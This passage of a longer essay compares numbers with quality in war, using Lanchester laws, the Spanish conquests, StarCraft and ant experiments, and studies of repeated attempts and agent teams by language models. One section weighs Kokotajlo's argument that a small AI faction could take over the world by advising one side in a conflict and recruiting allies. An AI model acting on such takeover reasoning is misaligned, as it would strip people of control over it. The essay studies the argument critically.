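| 1.5 | 4.3 | 0.92 |
| 1 (linear law) | 9.0 | 1.91 |

The drones are the better buy if n is above about 1.4. It may well be above that in air combat where all the aircraft can find each other, but it is probably below that when most of the drones cannot find a target.

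Other writers have reached similar conclusions from recent wars. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, expects armies to make growing numbers of cheap, precise weapons, and draws on both Lanchester's laws and the salvo equations, which Wayne Hughes devised for missile fights between ships. These equations subtract the missiles a defender can shoot down from the incoming salvo. If a defender can stop 40 missiles, a salvo of 40 does no damage, one of 60 gets 20 through, and one of 80 gets 40 through. Near that limit, a third more missiles can double the damage, a larger gain than under the square law.

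Cheap attackers can also exhaust an expensive defence. The EurAsian Times reports that Patriot interceptors cost around $4 million each, and that defenders often fire them at mass-produced Shahed drones costing a small fraction of that.

Supporters of expensive aircraft reply that a cheap one may not survive long enough to fire. The Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative American think tank, argued against buying the F-15EX, an updated F-15, because advanced anti-aircraft missiles would keep it away from a major opponent's territory. It added that stealth fighters, which are hard to detect on radar, often beat older types by more than 16 to 1 in training. Defense Daily's *F-35A Achieves 20-To-One Kill Ratio At Red Flag, General Says* reports an Air force general's claim that the F-35A, a stealth fighter, reached 20 to 1 in one exercise.

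If these ratios came from equal numbers, they would imply that odds of between 4 and 4.5 to 1 could cancel the stealth fighters' edge. But as with ACEVAL, the results depend heavily on the rules. Acquisition Talk's *Can the F-35 really achieve a 15 to 1 kill ratio* (2019) quotes the journalist Tyler Rogoway's objection that such a figure means little without other aircraft's ratios from the same exercise. The argument about survival is stronger than the training scores because it concerns how many aircraft reach the fight.

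Buying in quantity can also be difficult. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study of eight bottlenecks, including industrial capacity, testing and integration with existing forces.

Cheap drones may need better sensors because, according to the RAND study, AI will probably help forces hide by coordinating decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. A drone that cannot tell a decoy from a real target adds little to its side's strength. Better sensors would raise the drone's price, as would the fuel and airframe needed for long range. If a fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a drone, the drone's price can rise by only about 57 per cent before three drones cost as much as the fighter they are supposed to balance. If the drone's price doubled and the fighter kept its edge of 9, the three drones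 would cost 28 per cent more than the fighter, even under the square law.

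## Conquest by very small forces: Mexico, Peru and the argument about AI takeover

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are usually described as a few hundred men bringing down an empire of millions, a count that leaves out most of the people who fought on the Spanish side. By that count, the odds were far longer than in any battle between modern armies. Writers on AI risk often cite these conquests, largely because of Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), written for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Kokotajlo used them to argue that a small AI faction with a modest edge might take over the world.

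### Cortés in Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 soldiers, some 15 horses and a few cannon. The Mexica, better known as the Aztecs, ruled several million people from Tenochtitlan, a city of perhaps 200,000 on an island in a lake. Many of their subject cities kept their own rulers and paid tribute, often resentfully. The confederation of Tlaxcala, with about 300,000 people, had stayed independent through decades of war, although Mexica territory surrounded it.

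Tlaxcala fought Cortés that September with an army that a Spanish veteran later estimated at 50,000, and halted his advance. Tlaxcala's leaders then decided he would be more useful as an ally. If they had kept fighting, he would probably have got no further.

The Spaniards had steel swords and armour, crossbows, and a few guns that took about two minutes to reload. The Mexica had wooden swords edged with obsidian, which cut flesh very well but broke on metal. In *predictions questions about conquistadors* (2020), Kokotajlo checked his guesses about the conquests against a 1,400-page history and concluded that horses were the most important Spanish technology, ahead of steel armour, steel weapons and guns. Infantry can stop cavalry with long pikes, but the Mexica had never faced horses and didn't master pikes in time. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he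 said that many Spaniards swapped their steel armour for the local cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

In November 1519 Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, seized the emperor Moctezuma and ruled through him for months. According to a popular story, the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend names Cortés's chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, as one of the first to claim this in print. López de Gómara, who had never been to the New World, published the claim in 1552.

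Cortés had sailed in defiance of the governor of Cuba, who in 1520 sent a force about twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and took over its men. While he was away, the Spaniards he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred nobles at a festival, and the population rose against them. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards fled along a causeway. They lost perhaps 800 to 1,200 men, more than had landed with Cortés the year before, and about 4,000 Tlaxcalans. Cortés would have had almost nobody left without the men he had taken over from the governor's force.

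A week later, about 600 Spaniards and 800 Tlaxcalans met 10,000 to 20,000 warriors on the plain of Otumba. They were outnumbered by between 7 and 14 to 1. Under the square law, each of them would have had to be 51 to 204 times as effective as an opponent to win a fight to the finish. The battle ended much sooner, because a handful of horsemen charged the Mexica commander and killed him, and his army broke up.

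### The odds with the allies counted

Cortés returned in May 1521 to besiege Tenochtitlan. He had roughly 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 small warships built for the lake, and an estimated 50,000 to 200,000 allied warriors from Tlaxcala, Texcoco and other cities. Estimates of the defenders range from 80,000 to 300,000. Nobody made a reliable count of either side, and Spanish writers had good reason to exaggerate the enemy's numbers and play down their allies' part.

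| Attackers counted | Attackers | Defenders | Defenders per attacker | Edge needed, linear law | Edge needed, square law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniards only | 1,000 | 80,000 to 300,000 | 80 to 300 | 80 to 300 | 6,400 to 90,000 |
| Spaniards and allies, least favourable estimates | 51,000 | 300,000 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 35 |
| Spaniards and allies, most favourable estimates | 201,000 | 80,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

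Counting the allies changes the odds more than any plausible estimate of Spanish quality could, because they made up at least 98 per cent of the attacking force. Even in the least favourable row of the table, the odds are close to the tank odds the Israelis faced on the Golan in 1973. In the most favourable row, the attackers outnumber the defenders by 2.5 to 1.

The Spaniards still needed to fight better than the warriors around them if their coalition was outnumbered. Suppose 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 allies face 100,000 Mexica, and the allies fight exactly as well as the Mexica. Under MacKay's rule for mixed forces (average effectiveness times the square of total numbers), each Spaniard needs about 43 times a Mexica warrior's kill rate for the two sides to be equal. Without allies, each Spaniard would need 10,000 times that rate. Under the linear law, each would need 20 times the rate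 with the allies and 100 times without them. With 100,000 allies, the Spaniards would need no edge under either law.

Only a small part of either army could fight at once on a causeway or in a street, so the linear law is the better guide. The warships also drove the Mexica canoes off the lake and helped blockade the city, so hunger and thirst contributed much to its defeat.

On 30 June 1521 the Mexica defenders lured an assault column across a badly filled gap in a causeway. They captured between 40 and 66 Spaniards and killed or captured about 2,000 of the Spaniards' allies. Mexica priests then prophesied that the Spaniards would soon be dead, and most of the allies went home. Cortés largely stayed on the defensive until the prophesied day had passed and the allies had returned.

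The Spaniards could not have taken Tenochtitlan alone, and Tlaxcala had not managed to take it without them. The Spaniards brought the horses, cannon and ships. Their being outsiders may have mattered just as much, because cities that had fought each other for generations could follow Cortés more easily than they could follow one another.

### Pizarro at Cajamarca, 1532

Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca empire with 168 men, 62 of them on horseback. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the emperor Huayna Capac a few years earlier, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, was camped near the town of Cajamarca with an army usually estimated at 40,000 to 80,000.

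Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting. On 16 November 1532 Atahualpa came into the walled town square with perhaps 5,000 or 6,000 attendants, most of them unarmed, while the Spaniards waited in the buildings around it. The Spaniards fired their cannon, charged, seized Atahualpa and killed around 2,000 people without losing a man. Atahualpa's army outside withdrew.

By the usual count, Pizarro overcame odds of between 240 and 480 to 1. Those odds are useless for estimating a quality multiplier, since Atahualpa's army never fought and his attendants could hardly fight back. Pizarro's plan was to capture Atahualpa, and it worked because everything in the Inca state depended on one man's orders. For months afterwards, the Inca obeyed their captive emperor and collected a huge ransom in gold and silver. The Spaniards then killed him anyway and allied with his enemies from the civil war and with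 peoples the Inca had conquered.

Information probably mattered more than weapons in Peru. Pizarro had talked to Cortés beforehand, according to *predictions questions about conquistadors*, while the Inca had heard nothing about what had happened in Mexico.

The Incas learned quickly. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, rebelled and besieged fewer than 200 Spaniards, along with their allies, in Cuzco. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements by catching them in mountain gorges and rolling boulders down on them. When his general then attacked Lima on flat ground, Spanish cavalry killed him and the attack collapsed. The Spaniards' horses and steel gave them less of an advantage in the gorges than on the plain.

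### Isandlwana and Rorke's Drift

Two battles in southern Africa on 22 January 1879 allow a more precise comparison. A British column had invaded the Zulu kingdom. Its commander left about 1,750 men in camp below the hill of Isandlwana while he took the rest to look for the Zulu army. About 20,000 Zulus overran the camp. That afternoon, part of the same army attacked a small British supply post at Rorke's Drift, about 15 kilometres away, and failed to take it.

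| | Isandlwana | Rorke's Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Men on the British side | about 1,750 | about 150 |
| Zulus | about 20,000 | 3,000 to 4,000 |
| Zulus per man on the British side | 11 | 20 to 27 |
| Killed on the British side | about 1,300 | 17 |
| Zulus killed | 1,000 to 2,000 | at least 350 |
| British kill rate relative to Zulu, square law | 14 to 27 | 410 to 560 |

The odds at Rorke's Drift were about twice as bad, but the edge implied by the losses is at least 15 times larger. The last row counts only the dead, because nobody knows how many Zulus were wounded. British soldiers had the same single-shot rifle in both places, and the Zulus mostly had spears and old muskets.

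At Isandlwana, the riflemen stood in a thin line well over a kilometre long, far in front of the camp, with no barricade. The Zulus went round both ends. Once they were among the soldiers, a rifle was little better than a spear. The garrison at Rorke's Drift fought behind a wall of maize bags and biscuit boxes that was short enough to man completely. Attackers had to climb over it a few at a time, under fire from men they could hardly reach.

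The comparison is imperfect. Many of the African troops on the British side at Isandlwana had no rifles, which lowers the average there. The regiments that attacked Rorke's Drift had marched all day without food, and they gave up after about ten hours, when the garrison had nearly run out of ammunition. But these differences seem too small to explain a gap of at least 15 times. Rifles were far more effective when the men carrying them were close together and the enemy could not reach them.

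### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo said in a comment under his post that he was answering people such as Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He summarized their view as holding that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. It would therefore have to start out as strong as a major state or grow much faster than the rest of the world for a while. They thought such growth unlikely, because rapid progress in AI would probably be spread across many places.

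He later called a version of this view "The China Argument". China is far more capable than any individual human and still cannot take over the world, so an AI would supposedly need to be vastly more capable than any human to do so.

Kokotajlo thought the conquistadors showed otherwise. They had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and often fought among themselves. Their technology was better than their enemies' but far from unbeatable. He doubted that it was enough, because 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would probably not have conquered Mexico. He guessed that the missing factor was the Spaniards' strategic and diplomatic cunning, gained from earlier conquests. An AI might therefore need only a similar advantage to take over, even in a world full of other AI systems that were almost as good and mostly under human control.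 He imagined it advising one side in a human conflict and gradually becoming the real ruler of the winners.

In his talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process. The conqueror persuades people to obey by looking like a better bet than rival rulers and by beating those rivals one at a time. Each victory brings new allies for the next fight. Robert Clive won the Battle of Plassey in Bengal in much this way in 1757. He had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, but he had persuaded the commander of much of the opposing army to hold his troops back.

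This is a good account of what happened in Mexico, but it weakens the claim about power. By 1521 the coalition against the Mexica was probably about as strong as they were, and may have been much stronger. For a while Cortés's power grew faster than that of everyone around him, which was one of the two routes Grace and Christiano had allowed. The conquest shows that such growth can come from recruiting other people's armies, without an explosion of new technology. That is an important correction to their view, though a smaller one than Kokotajlo claimed.

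The conquests also provide no multiplier for converting strength on paper into strength in reality. In the discussion after the talk, Kokotajlo said that from an inventory of the conquistadors' assets he would have expected them to beat a force ten times their size, but they beat empires 10,000 times their size. Another participant answered that conquest may spread like an epidemic, so that once the conqueror's advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest depends mainly on how many people there are to conquer. Kokotajlo agreed and gave up on the idea of such a multiplier.

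The two advantages he described are also less modest than he suggested. The Mexica had no iron, horses or cannon, so the technological gap was not small, even if Spaniards could still be killed. It is hard to see how that gap compares with a lead of a few months between AI developers. The evidence for superior cunning is mixed. Before reading the history, Kokotajlo gave a 65 per cent chance that he would conclude the Mexica were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, but afterwards he graded the answer as unclear. He was also surprised by how good their intelligence about Cortés had been. In Peru, the Spaniards' advantage in cunning was much clearer, but it came largely from knowing a trick that the Inca had never heard of.

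### Barnett's objection about disease

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, replied that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause. He argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases had shattered these societies, and that technology and strategy had relatively little to do with the outcome. He pointed out that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, although he thought many African states were no more advanced than the Aztecs or the Inca. Africans had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas.

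Kokotajlo answered that even a 90 per cent loss of strength would only turn odds of 10,000 to 1 into 1,000 to 1. Barnett thought a society that had lost nine-tenths of its people would barely function, because its chain of command would be in ruins. Kokotajlo's arithmetic also understates the effect of the losses under the square law. If an enemy loses nine-tenths of its warriors, the edge needed to beat it falls tenfold under the linear law but a hundredfold under the square law, even if the survivors are as well organized as before.

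However, the chronology in Mexico supports Kokotajlo, and Barnett was wrong to say that disease had broken Mexico before the Spaniards came. Smallpox arrived in 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés, after he had allied with Tlaxcala and captured Moctezuma. It reached Tenochtitlan only after the Mexica had driven the Spaniards out. It also killed many Tlaxcalans, including one of their leaders. That first epidemic probably killed well under 90 per cent of the population.

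But the city fell after the epidemic, which had killed Moctezuma's successor and much of the population. Kokotajlo concluded from his reading that Cortés had a better than 10 per cent chance of winning without disease, and possibly more than 50 per cent. Even if that's right, disease could have made an unlikely victory likely. Barnett's case is stronger for Peru, because the epidemic that killed Huayna Capac set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

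Kokotajlo noted that, as far as he knew, the Black Death did not leave Europe open to conquest by small bands of adventurers. This suggests that disease alone isn't enough to make such conquests possible, but it may still have been necessary in Mexico and Peru.

Barnett also asked why anyone should expect an AI to emerge in a world already in such disarray. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", arguing that civil wars and rebellions make such times fairly common. He withdrew the limit after reading three books on the conquests. The history he read supports withdrawing it for the early part of Cortés's campaign, but much less so for Peru.

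### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

Kokotajlo's other reply to Barnett was the case of Afonso de Albuquerque, who fought people with the same immunities as his own men. In 1506 Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing the main ports. He usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers, and his enemies sometimes had more cannon than he did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, where about 1,200 men beat a garrison that the Portuguese estimated at 20,000.

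This shows that a small European force could win against long odds without help from disease. But Albuquerque took ports rather than empires, which Barnett thought made him a poor precedent for world takeover. Kokotajlo replied that Malacca was itself a state, with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had.

Albuquerque also had local allies and better ships. The ships let him choose where to fight, bring his whole force to one port and leave if things went badly. The big land powers of India had little at stake in most of these places. Disease doesn't explain his victories, but he also didn't conquer a large society, which is what made Mexico and Peru so striking.

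Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, so the Portuguese never closed the Red Sea route, and Kokotajlo was wrong to write that Albuquerque had completed the plan by that year. He also took part in a disastrous attack on Calicut in 1510, and lost Goa once before capturing it for good.

### The failed expeditions

In a later review of *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo said the argument had held up very well. He still thought many people he respected overestimated how powerful an AI would have to be to take over. As an example, he cited a report in which Joe Carlsmith gave a power-seeking AI only a 40 per cent chance of taking over even after it had escaped and done a trillion dollars of damage.

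He checked his predictions against William Prescott's history from the 1840s. Commenters warned him about relying on it, and historians have since moved far from Prescott's account. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of recent books, describes a generation of research based on documents in Indigenous languages. These historians avoid sorting the two sides into clear winners and losers, and they don't accept the popular explanations from technology and disease. This is awkward for both Barnett's argument and Kokotajlo's.

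Kokotajlo expected people to accuse him of choosing only cases that supported his argument. He answered that three such conquerors from one small region within about 30 years could not be a coincidence. He had started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted there would be others like them, and only then found Albuquerque. He added that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there was no long list of similar targets that the conquistadors had failed to conquer.

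His prediction was a fair test of whether there were more successes, but it couldn't reveal how often such attempts failed. When someone asked about failures after his talk, he mentioned perhaps six to a dozen parties that had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Several others met armed resistance that they could not overcome:

- In 1517 Francisco Hernández de Córdoba took about 110 men to Yucatán, without horses. The Maya killed around half of them.
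- Hernando de Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men and more than 200 horses. Roughly half the men got out alive four years later, and they had conquered nothing.
- Spain fought the Mapuche of southern Chile from the 1540s onwards and never subdued them.
- Chinese fleets beat the Portuguese off the coast of Guangdong in 1521 and 1522.

One commenter on *predictions questions about conquistadors* argued that the Maya held out better because they were already fragmented. The last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. The Mapuche had no emperor either, so capturing one person would not have made the rest obey. Pizarro's method required a centralized empire, and Cortés also needed a large population who hated their rulers enough to fight beside him.

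Kokotajlo claimed only that a small force can occasionally conquer a large society, and these failures don't refute that. But they do mean that we can't estimate how likely such a conquest is from the three famous successes alone.

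## Simulated armies and AI agents: tests of numbers against quality

With software, researchers can repeat the same contest hundreds of times, change one condition, and count the failures as well as the successes. They can't do this with a historical battle such as Cortés's siege of Tenochtitlan. Researchers have run such tests with armies in video games and with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models suit these tests well because researchers can run as many copies as their budget allows.

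### StarCraft and Age of Empires

In the strategy game StarCraft, each player builds an army from several kinds of unit, and a program that plays the game has to decide whether to attack or retreat. Such programs often simulate the coming fight first, which is slow. Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015), in *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft*, replaced the simulation with the same kind of formula that analysts have fitted to real battles. Army A beats army B if

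α · A^n > β · B^n

where A and B are the numbers of units, and α and β are their average strengths. They started with a strength equal to a unit's rate of damage times its hit points (the damage it can absorb), then adjusted the values using recorded battles.

The single exponent that fit best was about 1.56, near the middle of the range of 1 to 2 suggested by historical battles. At that exponent, a force outnumbered 3 to 1 on the field needs units about 5.6 times as strong. A unit with double the damage and double the hit points has 4 times the strength and is an even match for 2.4 ordinary units. The exponent probably falls between the linear law's 1 and the square law's 2 because some StarCraft units fight hand to hand and others shoot from a distance.

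To test the formula, Stanescu and colleagues generated battles between random armies of seven unit types. Both sides followed the same simple rules for moving and shooting, so neither had the better commander. The formula correctly predicted 89.8 per cent of 500 new battles after training on 10, and 93.2 per cent after training on 500. An earlier model, in which an army's strength rose only in proportion to its numbers, had scored 83.0 and 91.2 per cent on somewhat easier battles. The high accuracy is weak evidence for the exponent, since a linear rule with enough training did almost as well.

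They also put the formula into a program that played 200 games against each of six rivals. It won 60.8 per cent of its games when it used simulations to decide whether to attack, and 69.7 per cent when it used the formula with strengths learned from earlier games against each rival. More than half of that gain came from one rival. Even with the formula, the program won only 23.5 per cent of its games against another rival, which sheltered its infantry in bunkers. Stanescu and colleagues had to give a bunker five strengths, depending on how many soldiers were inside, and still could not allow for workers repairing it.

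They left out a seventh rival because their program never beat it. That rival built aircraft, while their program built only zealots, which fight on foot with blades and cannot hit anything in the air. A zealot's kill rate against aircraft is therefore zero, so building more zealots cannot make up for it.

An army's choice of which enemies to shoot first can also matter. *Combat Models for RTS Games* (2016) proposes a StarCraft predictor that is based on the square law and takes this choice as an input.

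Neither predictor accounts for terrain, which Lymbery, Webber and Didham studied in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023). They pitted a few Teutonic Knights, who are strong infantry, against many weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen in the game Age of Empires II. According to *Ant warfare* (2023), their own account of the work, small armies of knights could beat up to 50 swordsmen on open ground. When water divided the battlefield and forced the swordsmen through narrow gaps, nine knights could beat up to 70.

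If the knights in the open also numbered nine, the broken ground raised the odds they could overcome from 5.6:1 to 7.8:1. If the square law held exactly in the open, each knight had 31 times a swordsman's strength, and the result on broken ground fits an exponent of about 1.7. That is about a third of the way from the square law's exponent of 2 to the linear law's 1.

Lymbery and colleagues repeated the comparison with ants. They put 20 large Australian meat ants against up to 200 small Argentine ants in plastic containers that were either bare or had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips. This is a useful check because a game's programmers decide how its soldiers move and fight, and those decisions could have produced the first result.

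### Many attempts by a weaker model

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may fail at a problem once and solve it the next time. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured how far extra attempts could make up for a weaker model. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap model of the time, real bug reports and feature requests from software projects, and checked its fixes with the projects' own tests. It solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250 attempts. The best published result for a single attempt was then 43 per cent.

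They also compared it with two stronger models by price:

| Model | Attempts at each issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Five attempts by the weaker model therefore solved slightly more issues than one attempt by either of the stronger models, but far fewer than they would have if every issue had been equally hard. If each issue had the same 15.9 per cent chance of being solved, five independent attempts would solve 58 per cent of them. DeepSeek's model needed about 250 attempts to get that far, because it could solve some issues easily and others hardly ever.

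Brown and colleagues found that quality had a roughly fixed value in numbers within a family of related models: a weaker model needed about the same multiple of a stronger model's attempts to reach any given success rate on a task. The multiple depends on the task, and it can be infinite. On programming contest problems, a small model called Gemma-2B solved 0.02 per cent with one attempt per problem and 7.1 per cent with 10,000, while eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none.

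### Recognising the right answer

All these figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. That is fair when a program can check each attempt, as with formal proofs and much computer code. (Even then the check may be faulty. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3 per cent of the software issues gave inconsistent results on the same fix.)

Most of the benefit of extra attempts disappears without a reliable way to check the answers. On a set of maths problems, a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced at least one right answer for 82.9 per cent of the problems in 100 attempts, and for 98.4 per cent in 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tried picking one answer per problem by taking the most common one, by having another model score them, or by combining the two. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5 to 41.4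 per cent. The extra attempts mostly turn up right answers that are rare, so choosing the most common answer misses them.

The value of numbers therefore depends largely on the checker. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that, with a perfect checker, a later Llama model of the same size can match both GPT-4o and a Llama model almost nine times as large on two maths tests. Real checkers are imperfect, but combining several of them helps. The paper also reports that a very small model trained to imitate such a combination kept 98.2 per cent of the gain in accuracy with 0.03 per cent of the computation.

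Newer models show the same pattern. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, tested GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on 500 software repair tasks:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0% |
| Eight attempts, with AI judges choosing among them | 76.4% |
| Eight attempts, with a perfect choice | 79.0% |
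| Sixteen attempts, with a perfect choice | 79.2% |

The judges never saw the hidden tests that decided whether a repair was correct. They first rejected repairs that looked wrong, then compared the rest in pairs. The repairs they chose scored 76.4 per cent, which equals the published score of Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model from Anthropic, at a similar cost of about a dollar a task. The two scores come from different test conditions, so eight to one is only a rough estimate of the numbers needed to match the larger model's quality.

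Doubling the attempts again would barely have helped. About one task in five remained unsolved after eight attempts, whereas eight independent attempts at 67 per cent each would have left only about one in 7,000 if all the tasks had been equally hard. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call a task that a model has no chance of solving a blind spot. If q is the chance that one attempt succeeds on a given task, the share of tasks that k attempts can solve is the average of 1 − (1 − q)^k over all the tasks. As k grows, this share approaches but never exceeds the share of tasks for which q is above zero.

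A judge slightly better than chance can be useful if its errors are independent and it can vote many times. When comparing repairs from a different model, the judge chose the correct one about 54 per cent of the time, and about 59 per cent with access to the rest of the code. The number of votes needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the square of the margin over 50 per cent, so the better-informed judge would need about a fifth as many. In practice, access to the code raised the final success rate from 67.0 to 69.6 per cent, while perfect choices would have given 79.2 per cent.

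Some tasks have a score instead of a right answer, such as making a program run as fast as possible. For these, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, use a simple statistical model. If a model's scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ (the usual measure of spread), the best of N attempts scores on average

μ + σ · a_N

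where a_N is 0 for one attempt, about 1.5 for ten and about 2.5 for a hundred. This also gives the number of attempts a weaker model needs before its best score matches a stronger model's average:

| Stronger model's lead in average score | Attempts the weaker model needs |
|---|---|
| 1σ | about 4 |
| 2σ | about 27 |
| 3σ | about 440 |

The number of attempts the weaker model needs rises much faster than the stronger model's lead. But real scores often don't follow a bell curve. Many tasks have a maximum score, and a weaker model that sometimes reaches it can catch up with far fewer attempts than the table shows.

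### When teams help

In all the tests above, each attempt was separate. Researchers have also tested teams of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out a task over many steps. The results conflict, partly because the tasks and the amount of computation vary between studies.

The widest controlled comparison is Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested single agents and four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave a team the same total computation as the single agent. These are the changes in performance compared with a single agent:

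| Task | Kind of team | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | A coordinator directs the others | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Agents exchange messages as equals | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | Any of the four kinds | −39% to −70% |

Financial analysis splits into parts that several agents can work on at once. In the planning task, each step depends on the earlier ones, so extra agents have little to do in parallel. The agents also share a fixed budget, so each can reason less, and their messages to each other lose detail. Kim and colleagues also measured how much teams amplified errors, which was 17.2 times when members worked separately and 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work.

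Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. This threshold is unlikely to hold everywhere, since the statistical model behind it explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance. The model was better at ranking the options, and identified the best arrangement in 87 per cent of the cases held back to test it.

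Teams of AI agents beat repeated separate attempts at a task less often than they beat a single attempt. *PACE* (2026), which pools results from many studies, found that teams won 37 per cent of 358 comparisons with a single attempt, but only 24 per cent of 360 comparisons with repeated attempts. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team that used two to three times as much computation as a single agent only matched its performance. Teams of coding agents beat single agents in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), but at a much higher cost, and one kind of team took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long to finish.

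Wang and colleagues got better results from teams of AI agents by keeping the teams small and running many of them. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, on 12 long tasks ranging from proving theorems to speeding up code for graphics chips. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and a program scored its results. Teams had no manager or assigned roles, but their agents could post notes to a shared forum. The best of ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and scored 27 per cent higher on average.

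Teams of agents did better than separate agents because they shared notes. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, ten separate agents had an average best score of 69.1, while a team of ten averaged 79.0 using the same amount of computation. But one team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, and worse than a team of 64. A single large team produces only one result, so there is no other result to fall back on if its members settle on a poor approach. Adding a manager to the teams of ten generally made them worse, although a coordinator had helped in Kim and colleagues' financial task. Working without a manager may suit open-ended searches for a better solution more than work that divides easily into parts.

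At equal cost, the small model's teams also beat five separate agents running GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, on four of eight tasks. On one of these, formalising a mathematical proof, eight teams of ten scored 52.0 and the five stronger agents scored 47.9. To win that task, the smaller model needed 16 agents for every GPT-5.6-sol agent, and a program to pick the best of the eight teams' results. GPT-5.6-sol's scores were high but varied little from run to run, so buying more runs gained little.

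Other researchers have built teams of hundreds or thousands of agents. Wang and colleagues note that a team's score does not rise steadily with its size, and that large groups of language models, like large groups of people, tend to converge on one solution and stop exploring.

### A task with 32 steps

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need about a 96.3 per cent chance of success at each step to achieve that rate, because 0.963^32 is about 0.30.

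The same calculation gives the number of attempts that a less reliable system would need for an equal chance of succeeding at least once:

| Success rate at each step | Success rate over 32 steps | Attempts needed to match one by the best system |
|---|---|---|
| 96.3% | 30% | 1 |
| 90% | 3.4% | about 10 |
| 80% | 0.08% | about 450 |

A system that succeeds at 90 per cent of steps is only slightly worse at each one, but it needs ten times as many attempts. The gap depends on the length of the task. With 10 steps, it would need about 3 attempts to match one by the better system, and with 100 steps it would need almost 900. (The 96.3 per cent is itself uncertain. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, or 92 to 99 per cent at each step.)

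Checking each step can close the gap with much less work than starting again. Suppose the 90 per cent system can detect a failed step and retry it once. If the second try is independent of the first, the system gets through 99 per cent of steps and completes the whole task 72 per cent of the time. This takes about a tenth more work, whereas ten full attempts take ten times as much. But this doesn't work for some mistakes, because the system can't notice them at the time or can't undo them.

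The table also assumes that attempts fail independently. Copies of the same model have had the same training, so they tend to fail in the same places. Suppose the 90 per cent system's overall success rate of 3.4 per cent is an average over ten networks, with a 34 per cent success rate on one and zero on the other nine. On a network picked at random, ten attempts would then succeed just under 10 per cent of the time instead of 30, and even a million attempts would not raise the rate above 10 per cent. If every network includes a step that the system can't do at all, no number of attempts will succeed.

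Voting has a similar limit. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, a standard formula puts the number of independent agents that N agents are worth at

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1 between agents, a hundred agents are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes measuring this limit with a small trial before paying for a large group. Its more flexible formula covers both groups that reach a fixed limit and groups in which extra agents keep adding independent evidence. Mixing different models may raise the limit, since they are less likely than copies of one model to miss the same things.

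## Does a military multiplier carry over to one AI against many weaker ones?

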